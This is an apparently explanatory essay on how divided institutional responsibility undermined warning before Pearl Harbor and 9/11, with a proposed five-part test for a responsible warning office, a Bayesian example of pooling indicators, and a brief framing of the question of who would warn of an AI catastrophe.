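# Divided responsibility for warning: what intelligence reforms after Pearl Harbor and 9/11 suggest for AI

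## What a warning is and what being responsible for it involves

In intelligence work, a warning is a judgement that serious harm may be coming, delivered to someone who still has time to act. Permanent offices for producing such judgements mostly date from after the Second World War, and the United States has left an unusually full public record of building and rebuilding them. Two surprise attacks drove much of that work: Japan's attack on the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941, and al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington on 11 September 2001. The congressional Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946) faulted the commanders in Hawaii and also "the pitfalls of divided responsibility". Nearly sixty years later, the 9/11 Commission wrote that "responsibility and accountability were diffuse".

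Before both Pearl Harbor and 9/11, people in separate offices held pieces of a warning, but no single office was responsible for putting them together. The United States responded by creating new institutions, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947 and the Director of National Intelligence in 2005. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar problem. The companies that train the most capable models, government testing bodies and intelligence agencies may each see different signs of danger, and it is unclear which of them would be responsible for warning of an AI catastrophe.

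### Strategic and tactical warning

*Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a textbook that grew out of three decades as a US government analyst, states as an axiom that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", so an analyst's private conviction is not enough. The policymaker must also know that he has been warned. Grabo described a warning as a hypothesis that nobody can confirm or refute until it is too late, so it is always a judgement of probability.

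Warnings differ in how specific they are. Strategic warning tells a decision-maker that a kind of harm is becoming likely, but not exactly when or where. An analyst who reports that a neighbouring army has been massing for two months and will probably attack gives strategic warning, even if she cannot name the day. Tactical warning tells a decision-maker that a particular harmful event is about to happen or has begun. On the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack, Army radar detected the Japanese aircraft about 130 miles from Oahu, according to *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a study by the CIA's forerunner, the Central Intelligence Group. Promptly reporting that sighting to the commanders on the island would have given them tactical warning.

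With months of notice, a government can move forces, buy equipment or negotiate. Once radar detects an incoming attack, it can still launch fighters. In *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, Davis (2002) therefore distinguishes strategic warning, which officials need whenever a threat changes in level or character enough that they should reconsider how prepared they are, from tactical warning, which concerns when, where and how an adversary will strike. With either kind, analysts usually warn too late if they wait for proof, but they may not be believed if they warn without it.

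Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, reviewed decades of manuals, directives and scholarship and found that writers used the same warning terms in contradictory ways. Most Cold War definitions treated all warning before an attack began as strategic and left tactical warning to the military. A 2017 US Defense Department handbook used three levels, with typical lead times of months to years for strategic warning, days to weeks for "operational" warning, and hours or less for tactical warning. Proctor proposes dropping the strategic–tactical distinction and defining warning separately as a mission, a communication and a mindset. Proctor argues that fixed time limits let an organisation claim a subject, or disown an inconvenient one, by disputing dates, and that as a danger gets closer, it can be left with neither of two offices responsible for it.

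These objections apply more to the time limits than to the distinction. What a recipient can usefully do still depends on whether the warning identifies a specific event or only a kind of event, so the two categories remain useful as long as no one defines them by a number of months.

### The warning chain

Getting from a sign of danger to a response takes five steps. Someone must collect the sign, pool it with others, judge what they mean together, deliver that judgement, and act on it. Proctor describes a CIA study that called a similar sequence a "fragile chain of warning", in which a break at any step can bring failure.

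Collection fails when nobody gathers the signal or nobody reads it. Before Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers intercepted several significant Japanese messages that nobody translated until after the attack. The Central Intelligence Group noted that in one of them, Tokyo asked for the first time about certain defences of the fleet in the harbour.

Pooling means giving information from separate bodies to one person or group to judge. It failed in 1962, when one group of American analysts followed the Soviet Union and Berlin while another followed Latin America. Moscow apparently expected a settlement over Berlin that year. According to Grabo, the two groups worked largely apart almost until the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they mostly failed to see that Moscow's expectation might be related to Cuba. Much of the research that could have connected the two was done after the crisis.

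Analysts can misjudge a threat even when all the evidence is in one place. In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, intelligence analysts repeatedly concluded that Iraq was unlikely to start a war in the near term. They based this conclusion on the assumption that Iraq needed several years to recover from its long war with Iran. Davis explains that analysts rarely examined this assumption because so many of them shared it.

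Delivery failed in 1968, before the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. American analysts had a great deal of reliable reporting, but several pieces that bore directly on Soviet intentions apparently never reached senior intelligence officials, let alone policymakers. Grabo puts part of the blame on the volume of information, because nobody could report everything and some critical items were left out.

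The final break comes when a warning goes out and no action follows. Grabo's example is Korea in 1950, when an interagency committee judged on 15 November that major Chinese intervention in the war was likely. Nobody ordered a halt to the American and allied advance towards the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border, and on 26 November Chinese forces launched a massive offensive. Grabo treats this as a failure to act, yet concedes that nobody can say who read the committee's judgement or how many readers believed it. Without a record of who received a warning, an inquiry cannot tell whether officials failed to act on it or never received it.

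### What makes an office responsible

Assurances about responsibility are easy to give, but they don't ensure that anyone checks whether the information arrives. In February 1941 Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote to the Chief of Naval Operations about who in Washington had to keep him informed. If there was any doubt, he asked the Chief to "kindly fix that responsibility so that there will be no misunderstanding." He was told that Naval Intelligence was fully aware of its responsibilities. Yet for more than six months, two senior admirals in Washington assumed that Kimmel was receiving the decoded Japanese messages, and neither checked.

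A stricter standard has five parts. A responsible office:

- may see all the relevant information (access);
- must judge it (a duty);
- can ask for more;
- can reach a decision-maker;
- answers for failure.

The test was devised for this reference and has no official standing. Its closest precedent is a passage in which the 9/11 Commission said that each case it had examined lacked someone "firmly in charge" who could draw intelligence from anywhere in the government, assign tasks across agencies, track progress and quickly take obstacles to officials senior enough to resolve them.

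The usual obstacle to access is secrecy. In 1941 the general who ran the intelligence branch of the Army's intelligence staff was not allowed to see the decoded Japanese messages, even though one of his own colonels, on loan to a superior, delivered them to the approved readers. Responsibility for warning also requires a duty to judge, because people who are permitted but not required to warn tend to wait for someone else to do it. Proctor calls this the bystander effect and sees it as a risk under both common arrangements, since analysts may leave warning to a special team if there is one, or assume a colleague has dealt with it if they all share the task.

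Whoever is responsible for warning must be able to reach a decision-maker repeatedly. Grabo recalls that when analysts remind policy officials after a disaster of earlier briefings, the officials complain that the analysts did not say it often enough, or loudly enough. People can be held answerable for warning only if it was their job. When the 9/11 Commission published its report in July 2004, its chairman, Thomas Kean, named no single individual as responsible and said that senior officials bore "some element of responsibility", according to PBS's *Final 9/11 Report Cites Need for One Intelligence Chief* (2004). Answerability also requires records of who received which information. The Pearl Harbor committee found no system for recording who had seen which decoded message, which left junior officers dependent on their superiors' memories.

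An office can pass all five parts of the test and still be bad at its work. The same committee, though interested in reorganisation, wrote that no amount of coordination could compensate for a lack of alertness and imagination. Passing the test also does not put a warning office in charge of the response, which remains the decision-maker's job.

### What pooling can add

A small calculation shows how several agencies can each reason correctly and still give no warning. Indicators are observable events that are more likely if the feared harm is coming than if it is not. Cold War warning offices kept lists of them. In this example, an attack follows in 2% of months, officials raise the alarm once they put the chance of attack at 25%, and three agencies watch one indicator each. For simplicity, each indicator always appears before an attack and also appears in one out of five quiet months, which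 makes it five times as likely when an attack is coming.

Suppose that of 1,000 months, 20 precede an attack and 980 are quiet. The first agency sees its indicator in all 20 dangerous months and in 196 of the quiet ones, so when the indicator appears, the chance of an attack is 20 in 216, or about 9%. The other two agencies reach the same figure from their own indicators. All three stay silent, which is the correct decision given what each of them knows.

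One office that sees all three indicators is in a different position. If they arise independently in quiet months, they coincide in only one quiet month out of 125, which is about 8 of the 980. The chance of attack is now 20 in 28, or about 72%. The general rule, due to Thomas Bayes, multiplies the prior odds by the strength of each independent indicator:

odds of attack = (2 ÷ 98) × 5 × 5 × 5 ≈ 2.55 to 1, or about 72%

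Two indicators together would already give about 34%, so the alarm would have gone off if any two of the agencies had exchanged their evidence. If a superior had instead received the three reports of 9% and averaged them, the result would still have been 9%.

Nearly all of this gain depends on the indicators being independent. Suppose the other side holds a harmless military exercise in one quiet month out of five, and the exercise produces all three indicators at once. The indicators now coincide in 196 quiet months, and the chance of attack drops back to about 9%, so pooling has added almost nothing to the estimate. An office that kept multiplying as if the indicators were independent would announce a 72% chance and raise a false alarm. Pooling does give the office a reason to ask whether an exercise is under way, but the office can get an answer only if it has the power to request more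 information.

The figures are invented, and real warning offices don't have such clear numbers to work with. Grabo thought that how people interpreted the facts mattered more than how many facts they had. The exercise illustrates this, since the same three sightings can be strong or weak evidence depending on what one believes produced them.

### Degrees of success and failure

Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argued that a warning should be scored on three dimensions instead of being classed as a success or a failure, which is how inquiries and newspapers usually treat it. The analytical dimension covers whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time. The process dimension covers whether the warning travelled through the organisation to people who could act, and the political dimension covers whether those people were receptive to it. Each dimension has five grades,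 from full success to complete failure. Ikani tried the scheme on three cases: Britain's warnings of COVID-19, Russian interference in the 2016 US election, and the European Union's warnings before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Performance often varied across the dimensions.

Warning on Korea in 1950 would get a mixed score of this kind. By Grabo's account, the committee's analysis was substantially right, though it could have been clearer. The political grade would be close to the bottom, and the process is hard to grade because no one knows who read the judgement.

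The same warning can also be scored differently for different recipients. American agencies warned that Russia might invade Ukraine before it did so in February 2022, and the Biden administration accepted the warning. Ikani counts this as a success even though the invasion went ahead. The French and German governments remained unconvinced despite persistent American warnings, largely because they remembered the American intelligence failure over Iraq two decades earlier. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave overland. According to The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, even the policy response to this correct warning did not match its clarity and urgency.

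These verdicts reflect a disagreement about where a warning ends. For Grabo, the warning function has failed if the necessary action does not follow, however brilliant the analysis. Ikani asks only that decision-makers receive the warning in time, understand it and consider what to do, which leaves them free not to act. Grabo's standard is better for judging a government, but Ikani's is better for judging a warning office because it does not hold analysts responsible for a president's decision.

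Both standards are hard to apply to a warning that works, because when officials avert the harm, the warning can look like a false alarm. Hindsight also distorts judgments about failures. Before judging others, the 9/11 Commission asked itself whether insights that seemed apparent afterwards would have meant much to people at the time. Davis relays a suggestion from a 1996 working group on intelligence reform that avoids part of this difficulty by measuring readiness instead of surprise. A country that is highly prepared but surprised by a particular attack is better off than one that expects the attack and has not prepared.

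### The institutions, 1941 to 2026

| Date | Event or institution | Part in the history of warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor | Army, Navy and State Department each hold intelligence on Japan |
| 1946 | Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack reports on 20 July | Recommends complete integration of Army and Navy intelligence |
| 1947 | National Security Act creates the CIA | A central agency to bring intelligence together |
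| 1950–1975 | Watch Committee | Interagency judgements on signs of hostile action |
| 1978–2011 | National Intelligence Officer for Warning | A senior official with warning as the whole job |
| 2001 | Al-Qaeda attacks New York and Washington | Several agencies hold pieces of the case |
| 2004 | 9/11 Commission reports on 22 July; National Counterterrorism Center | The Center pools and analyses terrorism intelligence |
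| 2005 | Director of National Intelligence | Heads the Intelligence Community, the US government's intelligence agencies taken together |
| 2023–2026 | AI testing bodies, including the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation; a United Nations scientific panel on AI | Testing of AI models and assessment of their risks |

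## Pearl Harbor: intelligence divided among the Army, the Navy and the State Department

More than 300 Japanese aircraft from six carriers attacked Oahu at 7:55 a.m. on Sunday, 7 December 1941. In less than two hours, Japanese forces inflicted 3,435 casualties and destroyed or severely damaged 188 aircraft and eight battleships, according to the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack. By then the United States had been reading Japan's most secret diplomatic messages for more than a year. The committee opened its hearings in November 1945, after seven earlier inquiries, and much of its report concerns who saw those messages and why so little of their content reached Hawaii.

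The Army, the Navy and the State Department shared the intelligence work, and their only common superior was the president. The Army and the Navy each had codebreakers, an intelligence division and a war plans division. Most of the messages they decoded were about the negotiations with Japan, which the State Department was conducting.

### How the decoded messages reached their readers

"Magic" was the code name for the decoded messages between Tokyo and its embassies and consulates. Tokyo sent the most sensitive ones on a cipher machine that the Americans called Purple, which the Army's codebreakers had reconstructed. Consulates, including the one in Honolulu, used other codes, which the Americans could also read.

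The Army and the Navy shared the work of collecting the messages. In August 1940 the Navy had five stations listening to diplomatic traffic, from Maine to Washington State, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, and the Army ran its own. In *Was MAGIC Withheld from Kimmel and Short and, If So, Why?*, the Army cryptologist William Friedman describes what delayed the messages after they were intercepted. The radio circuits could not carry all the intercepts, so some went to Washington by ordinary mail. A few dozen people there were trying to keep up with Japanese message centres all over the world, and only a handful in either service could translate Japanese. Nobody gave the Honolulu traffic a high priority. Friedman cited this low priority as evidence against the theory that President Roosevelt knew of the attack and let it happen, since conspirators would have wanted those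 messages read first.

The Army and Navy had divided the work piecemeal. When a surge of work overwhelmed the Navy's codebreakers in the early 1930s, the Navy offered the Army a share of the diplomatic traffic but tried to keep that of the four main foreign naval powers, including Japan, according to *Cryptologic Challenge*. Much of the early cooperation was informal and depended on a friendship between Friedman and his Navy counterpart, Laurance Safford. Their superiors' attitudes varied, according to a Navy history quoted by the NSA, today's American codebreaking agency: "Some officers abetted, others acquiesced, and others forbade it." By 1941 the two services had settled on dividing the messages by date. The Army decoded and translated those from even days, the Navy those from odd days, and each gave the other copies.

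Officers then carried the translations in locked pouches to a short list of readers: the president; the Secretaries of State, War and Navy; General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff; Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations; and the heads of the war plans and intelligence divisions. The readers handed the papers back, so they had no file for comparing one day's messages with the previous week's. They also did not initial what they had read, which is why the committee later found no record of who had read the messages.

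The list left out people whose work depended on the material, including the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which was responsible for catching spies inside the United States. In February 1941 Tokyo sent its Washington embassy a detailed outline of the information it wanted from espionage, and nobody told the FBI, as the Central Intelligence Group noted in its study of the committee's report. Government regulations also barred the FBI from tapping the commercial cables over which the Honolulu consulate reported to Tokyo, according to Time's *Pearl Harbor Report*, a summary of an Army board's findings. General Hayes Kroner, who headed the Army branch that was supposed to work out what Japan was doing, was not on the list either and could not read the best evidence.

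The commanders in Hawaii were also left out: Admiral Kimmel and Lieutenant General Walter Short, whose Army command was responsible for defending the fleet's base. Friedman writes that Washington sent summaries of some messages to Hawaii in the first half of 1941, then stopped for fear that Japanese spies on Oahu would learn that the Americans had broken the codes. Washington did give a Purple machine to the British and another to the Navy in the Philippines. The Navy there got one because planners thought Japan might cut off the Philippines, which hardly anyone thought would happen to Hawaii.

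Officials had reason to fear that Japan would discover its codes had been broken. In a secret letter of 1944, which Friedman reprints, Marshall described how another American agency had searched Japanese offices in Portugal without telling the codebreakers. Japan then changed its military attachés' code throughout the world, and more than a year later the Americans had still not broken the new one. The committee accepted that Washington could not send every message to every commander. But it complained that officials had come to value the secret of the broken codes above the information the codes yielded, when a careful paraphrase could have protected both. Friedman thought the Army and Navy could have sent the important messages to Hawaii in full, using their own ciphers.

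### Who was supposed to interpret them

Inside the Navy Department, two divisions disagreed about which of them should judge what Japan would do. Naval Intelligence gathered and distributed information about foreign navies. The War Plans Division, under Rear Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner, drafted the warnings to the fleet. Turner maintained that War Plans was also responsible for judging an enemy's intentions, which left Naval Intelligence to report facts such as the location of Japanese ships.

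The committee called relations between Naval Intelligence and War Plans "wholly unsatisfactory" and blamed War Plans in particular for guarding its prerogatives. As a result, Admiral Wilkinson, the Director of Naval Intelligence, and Captain McCollum, who ran his Far Eastern section, did not know enough about what War Plans was telling the fleet. War Plans had claimed the right to interpret Japan's intentions for the fleet, but its head, Turner, was one of the two admirals who assumed that Kimmel was receiving Magic, and so he believed the fleet already had the evidence. In February 1941 Kimmel had written to ask whether Naval Intelligence or Operations was responsible for informing him. The reply named Naval Intelligence, which had a weaker claim than War Plans to interpret intelligence.

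The Army made a similar assumption about the Navy. It did not send the contents of Japanese messages to its field commanders because it considered its codes less secure than the Navy's. General Sherman Miles, the head of Army intelligence, testified that he believed the Navy would promptly pass such material to Short's headquarters. For that to work, the Navy had to send the material to Kimmel, and Kimmel had to recognise what mattered and tell Short. Miles had no arrangement for finding out if either step failed.

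The State Department held information that the Army and Navy needed to interpret Magic correctly. According to Time, the Army board thought it significant that the Secretary of War had to call on the Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, to find out that the talks with Japan had in effect ended. The board also described constant meetings between the heads of the three departments, and the Central Intelligence Group likewise reported close cooperation among them. Most of the gaps in cooperation were at lower levels, among the divisions whose officers had time to study the messages.

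### Where four signals stopped

On 24 September 1941 Tokyo asked its Honolulu consulate to report the locations of warships in Pearl Harbor by area. On 15 November it asked for these ship-berthing reports at least twice a week, at irregular times and with extra care for secrecy. American translators finished translating that message on 3 December. The berthing messages reached the intelligence and war plans divisions in Washington, but nobody forwarded them to Hawaii. The committee found that the officers in those divisions had not thought carefully about the messages or asked about their significance.

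Those officers had an excuse, because Japan was also collecting information on naval installations at Seattle, San Diego, Panama and Manila, which made its interest in the ships at Pearl Harbor a weak indicator of an attack there. Wilkinson testified that the Japanese were known as "meticulous seekers for every scrap of information". Many witnesses said that only a small part of the available material pointed to Pearl Harbor, a difficulty that the historian Roberta Wohlstetter later described as signals lost in noise. The committee agreed that nobody could have read the messages as a plan to bomb the harbour, but it still thought that they showed a particular interest in the fleet's base and that Kimmel and Short should have had them. Japanese officials interrogated after the war did not list the berthing reports among the information the attackers had used, but this makes little difference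 to the committee's argument.

In the first days of December, Magic revealed that Tokyo was ordering its diplomats to destroy their codes and confidential papers, which governments do when they expect war. Nearly all the witnesses considered this the most significant sign of imminent war to arrive between 27 November and 6 December. The Navy Department did pass this on, and Kimmel received such information four times between 3 and 6 December. He told the committee he had not considered it vitally important, and he did not mention it to Short. Short testified that it would have affected him "more than any other matter" and led him to order a more serious alert.

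The committee called Kimmel's silence "inexcusable", but Short may have received the information anyway. According to the Central Intelligence Group, Short's assistant intelligence officer heard about the code-burning from Navy sources on about 3 December and about the Honolulu consulate from the FBI. The committee's majority saw evidence that this reached Short, while the minority report treated the question as open. If it did reach him, it came from a junior officer, without any official statement of what it meant. The committee recommended that commanders receive crucial intelligence together with the best estimate of its significance, which would have helped Kimmel too.

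Japan's reply to the last American diplomatic note came in fourteen parts. Officers in both departments failed to get the first thirteen to Marshall and Stark on the evening of 6 December. The next morning the codebreakers read a separate instruction to deliver the reply at one o'clock that afternoon, Washington time, which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii. The committee thought this "one o'clock" message should have suggested Japanese military action somewhere at that hour. Stark hesitated to send it to the Pacific outposts because he believed they were already alert and did not want to confuse them. Marshall drafted a warning as soon as he saw the message, and the warning left Washington at about noon, according to the Roberts Commission, the first official inquiry, whose findings appeared in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*. That was nearly an hour and a half before the first bombs fell. The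 Army's radio could not reach Hawaii that morning, so the signals officer sent the warning by commercial telegraph without telling Marshall about the problem, and it arrived after the attack.

The last of the four signals came from a radar station on Oahu. According to Time, Short had been trying to get radar stations built, and Marshall had explained to him that the National Park Service objected to structures that would spoil the view. By December only a few stations were working, and few men were trained to run them. At about seven on the morning of the attack, Private Joseph Lockard and another soldier detected a large group of aircraft to the north and telephoned the Army's information centre. The lieutenant on duty had almost no experience of the job. He knew that American bombers were due from California, assumed these were the aircraft on the radar, and told the two soldiers not to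 worry.

The Navy, meanwhile, had a report that the destroyer Ward had attacked a submarine near the harbour entrance. The report reached the naval base's watch officer at 7:12, the Roberts Commission found, but nobody in the Navy told Short. Within about ten minutes, the Army had detected unidentified aircraft and the Navy had learned of a hostile submarine, but no one was in a position to consider the two reports together. An officer who had both would have found it much harder to believe that the aircraft were friendly bombers.

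Even that might have helped only partly. Time reported that the commission also found the Army's aircraft were at four hours' notice to fly, and the radar contact came less than an hour before the bombs. With that much notice, gun crews could have been at their guns and some pilots in the air, but to have his fighters ready, Short would have had to raise their state of readiness days before. That decision belonged to the strategic warning stage and depended on how he and Kimmel had interpreted the warnings sent to them in November.

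### Two commanders, each counting on the other

Washington sent both commanders warnings on 27 November, and the Navy described its dispatch to Kimmel as a war warning. Short thought the main danger was sabotage. Time notes that 37% of Hawaii's population was of Japanese origin and that Short did not want to alarm people with visible preparations. He ordered an alert against sabotage only, and his aircraft were parked wing to wing on the airfields, which made them easy to guard. He reported this alert to Washington, and the committee later criticised the War Department for not following up on his reply.

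Both Short and Kimmel thought that Hawaii was protected, but each had made his part of the defence depend on a precaution that the other was not taking. Short assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, which would have found the carriers far out at sea. Kimmel assumed that the Army would put its radar, anti-aircraft guns and fighters on alert. The committee pointed out that these assumptions made sense only if both men had an attack from outside in mind, yet they continued to accept the estimate that Hawaii was safe from air attack.

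The Army and Navy commanders in Hawaii had been less confident earlier in 1941. In January the Secretary of the Navy put air bombing at the top of a list of dangers to the base. In February Kimmel wrote that a surprise attack was possible, and in March the commanders of the Army's and Navy's air defences produced a joint estimate that described a sudden raid without warning. The Roberts Commission found that by December Kimmel, his Army counterpart and their senior staff were convinced that the chance of an air raid was practically nil while the fleet was in Hawaii. According to *Critical Period*, a part of the Army board's report, Kimmel later told the board that no intelligence had given him reason to expect one. The possibility of a raid had been recorded, but neither commander was asking whether new evidence had made it more likely.

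The inquiries disagreed about how well Kimmel and Short had worked together. The Navy's own court of inquiry found that they were friends, that they always conferred when either received a message bearing on Japan, and that each knew enough about the other's measures (Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack, *Report of Navy Court of Inquiry*, 1946). The Roberts Commission had found that in the ten days before the attack they did not discuss what their warnings and orders meant. The code-burning reports are strong evidence against the court's finding, since Kimmel received four of them and by his own account told Short about none. The 1946 committee seems to have had the friendship in mind when it headed one of its lessons "Personal friendship, without more, should never be accepted in lieu of liaison".

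Military leaders in Washington made much the same mistake. The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995), a review of the two officers' treatment, concluded that the commanders were depending on Washington for timely tactical warning if Hawaii became a target. The leaders in Washington believed that the November warning would make the commanders more vigilant, and did not look closely at what the commanders were doing.

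The Army and the Navy still failed to exchange information after the attack. The radar unit plotted the Japanese aircraft flying back north, which could have shown the Navy where to search for the carriers, but Kimmel said he did not receive the plot for two days. The Army also found a chart in a Japanese aircraft that showed the carriers' position, but the Navy did not see it until the afternoon of the attack.

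### What the committee concluded

The committee placed "ultimate and direct responsibility" for failing to meet the attack on the Army and Navy commands in Hawaii. It found that Kimmel and Short had failed to coordinate their defences, exchange significant intelligence and understand the intelligence they already had. The committee also faulted the intelligence and war plans divisions in Washington over the berthing messages and the "one o'clock" message. Two senators, Owen Brewster and Homer Ferguson, filed a minority report, but the Central Intelligence Group judged that it did not materially change the findings on intelligence.

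Several witnesses told the committee that the fault lay with the system for coordinating and evaluating intelligence, not with anyone's poor judgement. The committee gave this "only partial credence", since it did not think that coordination could replace alertness and imagination, but it also concluded that the system had been "seriously at fault". The record supports both findings. Kimmel had the code-burning reports and could have telephoned Short without any reorganisation. But nobody in Hawaii could have seen the significance of the berthing messages, because Washington never sent them there.

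It is much less certain that full access to Magic would have saved the fleet. General Charles Willoughby, intelligence chief to General Douglas MacArthur, the Army's commander in the Philippines in 1941, swore in 1945 that the sequence of messages would have led a competent officer "instantly to the inescapable conclusion" that Pearl Harbor was a target, but by then he knew the outcome. Marshall had written the year before that the diplomatic messages did not refer to any intentions towards Hawaii until the last one, which the Americans read on 8 December. The Philippines offer a rough comparison. The Navy there had a Purple machine, yet Japanese aircraft caught MacArthur's planes on the ground hours after he had learned of the attack on Hawaii. Friedman concluded that interpreting Magic mattered as much as having it. However, Willoughby complained that the Navy monopolised the material and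 passed on what it chose, so the Army there may not have been able to read everything. The committee called it "problematical" what Kimmel and Short would have done with the missing intelligence.

None of the offices in 1941 met the five-part test of a responsible office. Naval Intelligence could read Magic, but it lacked full access to the dispatches going to the fleet and had no secure authority to judge Japan's intentions. War Plans claimed that authority and could reach Stark, but its chief never checked what Kimmel was receiving. The leaders of Army intelligence had Magic but withheld it from the head of their own intelligence branch. Kimmel and Short had a clear duty to judge threats to Hawaii but lacked access to much of the evidence. They were also the first to be held accountable, losing their commands on 17 December, ten days after the attack, while Stark kept his post until the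 following March. In Washington, it was much harder to hold anyone accountable without a record of who had read the intelligence.

The committee proposed a "complete integration of Army and Navy intelligence agencies", staffed by officers with a talent for the work who would stay in it for years without harming their careers. It thought both departments had treated intelligence as just another tour of duty. A merger would have ended the Army's reliance on the Navy to inform Short. It would have done less about the other divisions of 1941, because it did not include the State Department or the FBI, and the proposal did not settle whether intelligence officers or war planners should judge what an enemy meant to do. Congress did not carry out the merger, and when it created the CIA a year later, it let the Army and the Navy keep their own intelligence services.

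## 11 September 2001: a case that no agency managed as a whole

When Congress created the CIA in 1947, it gave the new agency no police powers or internal security functions. The FBI had lobbied to keep that work, and there were fears of creating an American Gestapo, according to *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. The division still held in 2001, when the CIA tracked al-Qaeda and its leader, Osama bin Laden, overseas and the FBI was responsible for terrorists inside the United States. The men who hijacked four airliners on 11 September had come from abroad to attack American cities, so each agency was responsible for only part of the case.

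### The CIA abroad, the FBI at home

The FBI worked mainly through 56 field offices, whose chiefs largely set their own priorities. It measured performance by arrests and convictions, which long intelligence investigations rarely produced. The New York office ran every case involving bin Laden and held most of what the FBI knew about him, so other offices had little reason to work on the subject. The FBI had never completed an assessment of the overall terrorist threat to the United States.

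The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, did not seek warrants to collect communications between people in the United States and foreign countries. It regarded that as the FBI's job and did not want to appear to be targeting people at home.

Another barrier inside the FBI separated intelligence work from criminal investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created special warrants for surveillance of foreign powers and their agents in the United States. Courts interpreted the law to require that intelligence be the main purpose of this surveillance, so prosecutors could hear about the results but could not direct the collection. In 1995 the attorney general issued procedures that required sharing this material with prosecutors, but a Justice Department office made itself the only channel and threatened to stop presenting the FBI's warrant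 requests if anyone went around it. The FBI's deputy director told agents that sharing too much could end a career.

Agents came to believe that they could not give any intelligence to colleagues working on criminal cases, even those on the same squad, although the 1995 procedures contained no such rule. People called the resulting barriers "the wall". Three reviews between 1999 and 2001 found that information was not getting through.

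### A summer of warnings about attacks abroad

In the summer of 2001, intelligence agencies gave the government strategic warning of a large al-Qaeda attack. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* takes its title from George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, who used the phrase when describing that summer to the Commission. Few reports named a place, and officials assumed the attack would come overseas. They closed the embassy in Yemen and moved the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain.

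Much less happened within the United States. On 5 July Richard Clarke, the White House coordinator for counterterrorism, had the CIA brief the immigration, aviation, customs and other domestic agencies. Attendees recalled being told not to pass the information on, and an immigration official who asked for a summary to send to field offices never received one. An article in the president's daily intelligence briefing of 6 August, "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US", mentioned about 70 FBI investigations related to bin Laden. President Bush found the number heartening, but the CIA had repeated what the FBI told it, and nobody had examined what the investigations consisted of.

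The Commission concluded that foreign intelligence agencies were watching for attacks overseas while domestic agencies waited for evidence of terrorist cells already in the country. It wrote, "No one was looking for a foreign threat to domestic targets." Three leads might have made the general warning more specific.

### Two known suspects enter the country

Late in 1999 NSA analysts picked up communications about the travel plans of men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem, and rightly suspected a terrorist operation. The NSA's own database contained enough information to identify Nawaf as Nawaf al-Hazmi. But the NSA saw its job as answering requests from agencies such as the CIA, and nobody asked it to identify him, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*. With the full name, the State Department could have found that Hazmi had been issued a US visa in the same city and at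 almost the same time as Khalid al-Mihdhar.

In January 2000 the CIA tracked Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, and learned about his visa. An FBI officer on loan to the CIA's Counterterrorist Center drafted a message informing the FBI, but it was never sent. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) tentatively attributes this to a wrong format or a need for editing. According to Voice of America's *Government Report Finds FBI Missed Clues About Terrorists Who Planned 2001 Attacks*, the Justice Department's inspector general found that a CIA supervisor had prevented an agent from sending the FBI information on one of the hijackers. The day the message was drafted, a CIA officer cabled colleagues that the FBI already had the information. The CIA's inspector general found no sign that anyone at the Center had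 checked.

The CIA lost the two men in Bangkok, and they landed in Los Angeles on 15 January. A cable reporting Hazmi's flight arrived in March. Between January and March, some 50 to 60 people read at least one of six CIA cables about the men's travel, including officers on loan from the FBI and the NSA. No one put either man on the State Department's watchlist of suspected terrorists, although the Center had reminded all CIA field offices in December of their duty to watchlist suspects. This looks like a large-scale case of the bystander effect that Proctor described. A lack of interest at the top cannot explain it, since *Staff Statement 2*, a paper by the Commission's staff, describes al-Qaeda as the country's leading national security priority at the time.

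The CIA got another chance in January 2001. A source it shared with the FBI looked at a photograph from Kuala Lumpur and recognised Khallad, an al-Qaeda operative who had helped direct the bombing of the USS Cole three months earlier. The source spoke almost no English and the FBI agent working with him did not know his languages, but the CIA officer usually did not translate. The CIA recorded the identification in internal reports that the FBI could not read. Tenet later testified that the FBI had known of it from the beginning, but the 9/11 Commission examined the documents and concluded that the FBI had not.

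On 11 June an FBI analyst and a CIA analyst went to New York and showed photographs from the meeting to the agents investigating the Cole bombing. The agents asked why anyone had been following these people. The FBI analyst had read NSA reports on the meeting but believed that she could not share them with criminal investigators. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight and Khallad but volunteered none of it. He later said that he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst assumed that he would have spoken up if he knew the answers. Mihdhar, who had left the United States a year earlier, received a new visa on 13 June and flew to New York on 4 July.

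Another FBI analyst, on loan to the CIA, put the story together on 21 August, after a colleague had asked her to go through the old cables in her free time. The State Department added both men to its watchlist on 24 August, but that list was for consular and border officials. The aviation authorities' separate no-fly list had 12 names, compared with about 60,000 on the State Department's.

FBI headquarters sent New York a request to find Mihdhar on 28 August and marked it "routine", which gave the office 30 days. When one of the Cole investigators asked to help, the headquarters analyst mistakenly told him that the wall prevented it. He could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing criminal case. The search went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. On 11 September that agent asked the Los Angeles office for help. Mihdhar and Hazmi were aboard American Airlines Flight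 77 that morning when it hit the Pentagon, according to the staff of the congressional Joint Inquiry into the attacks.

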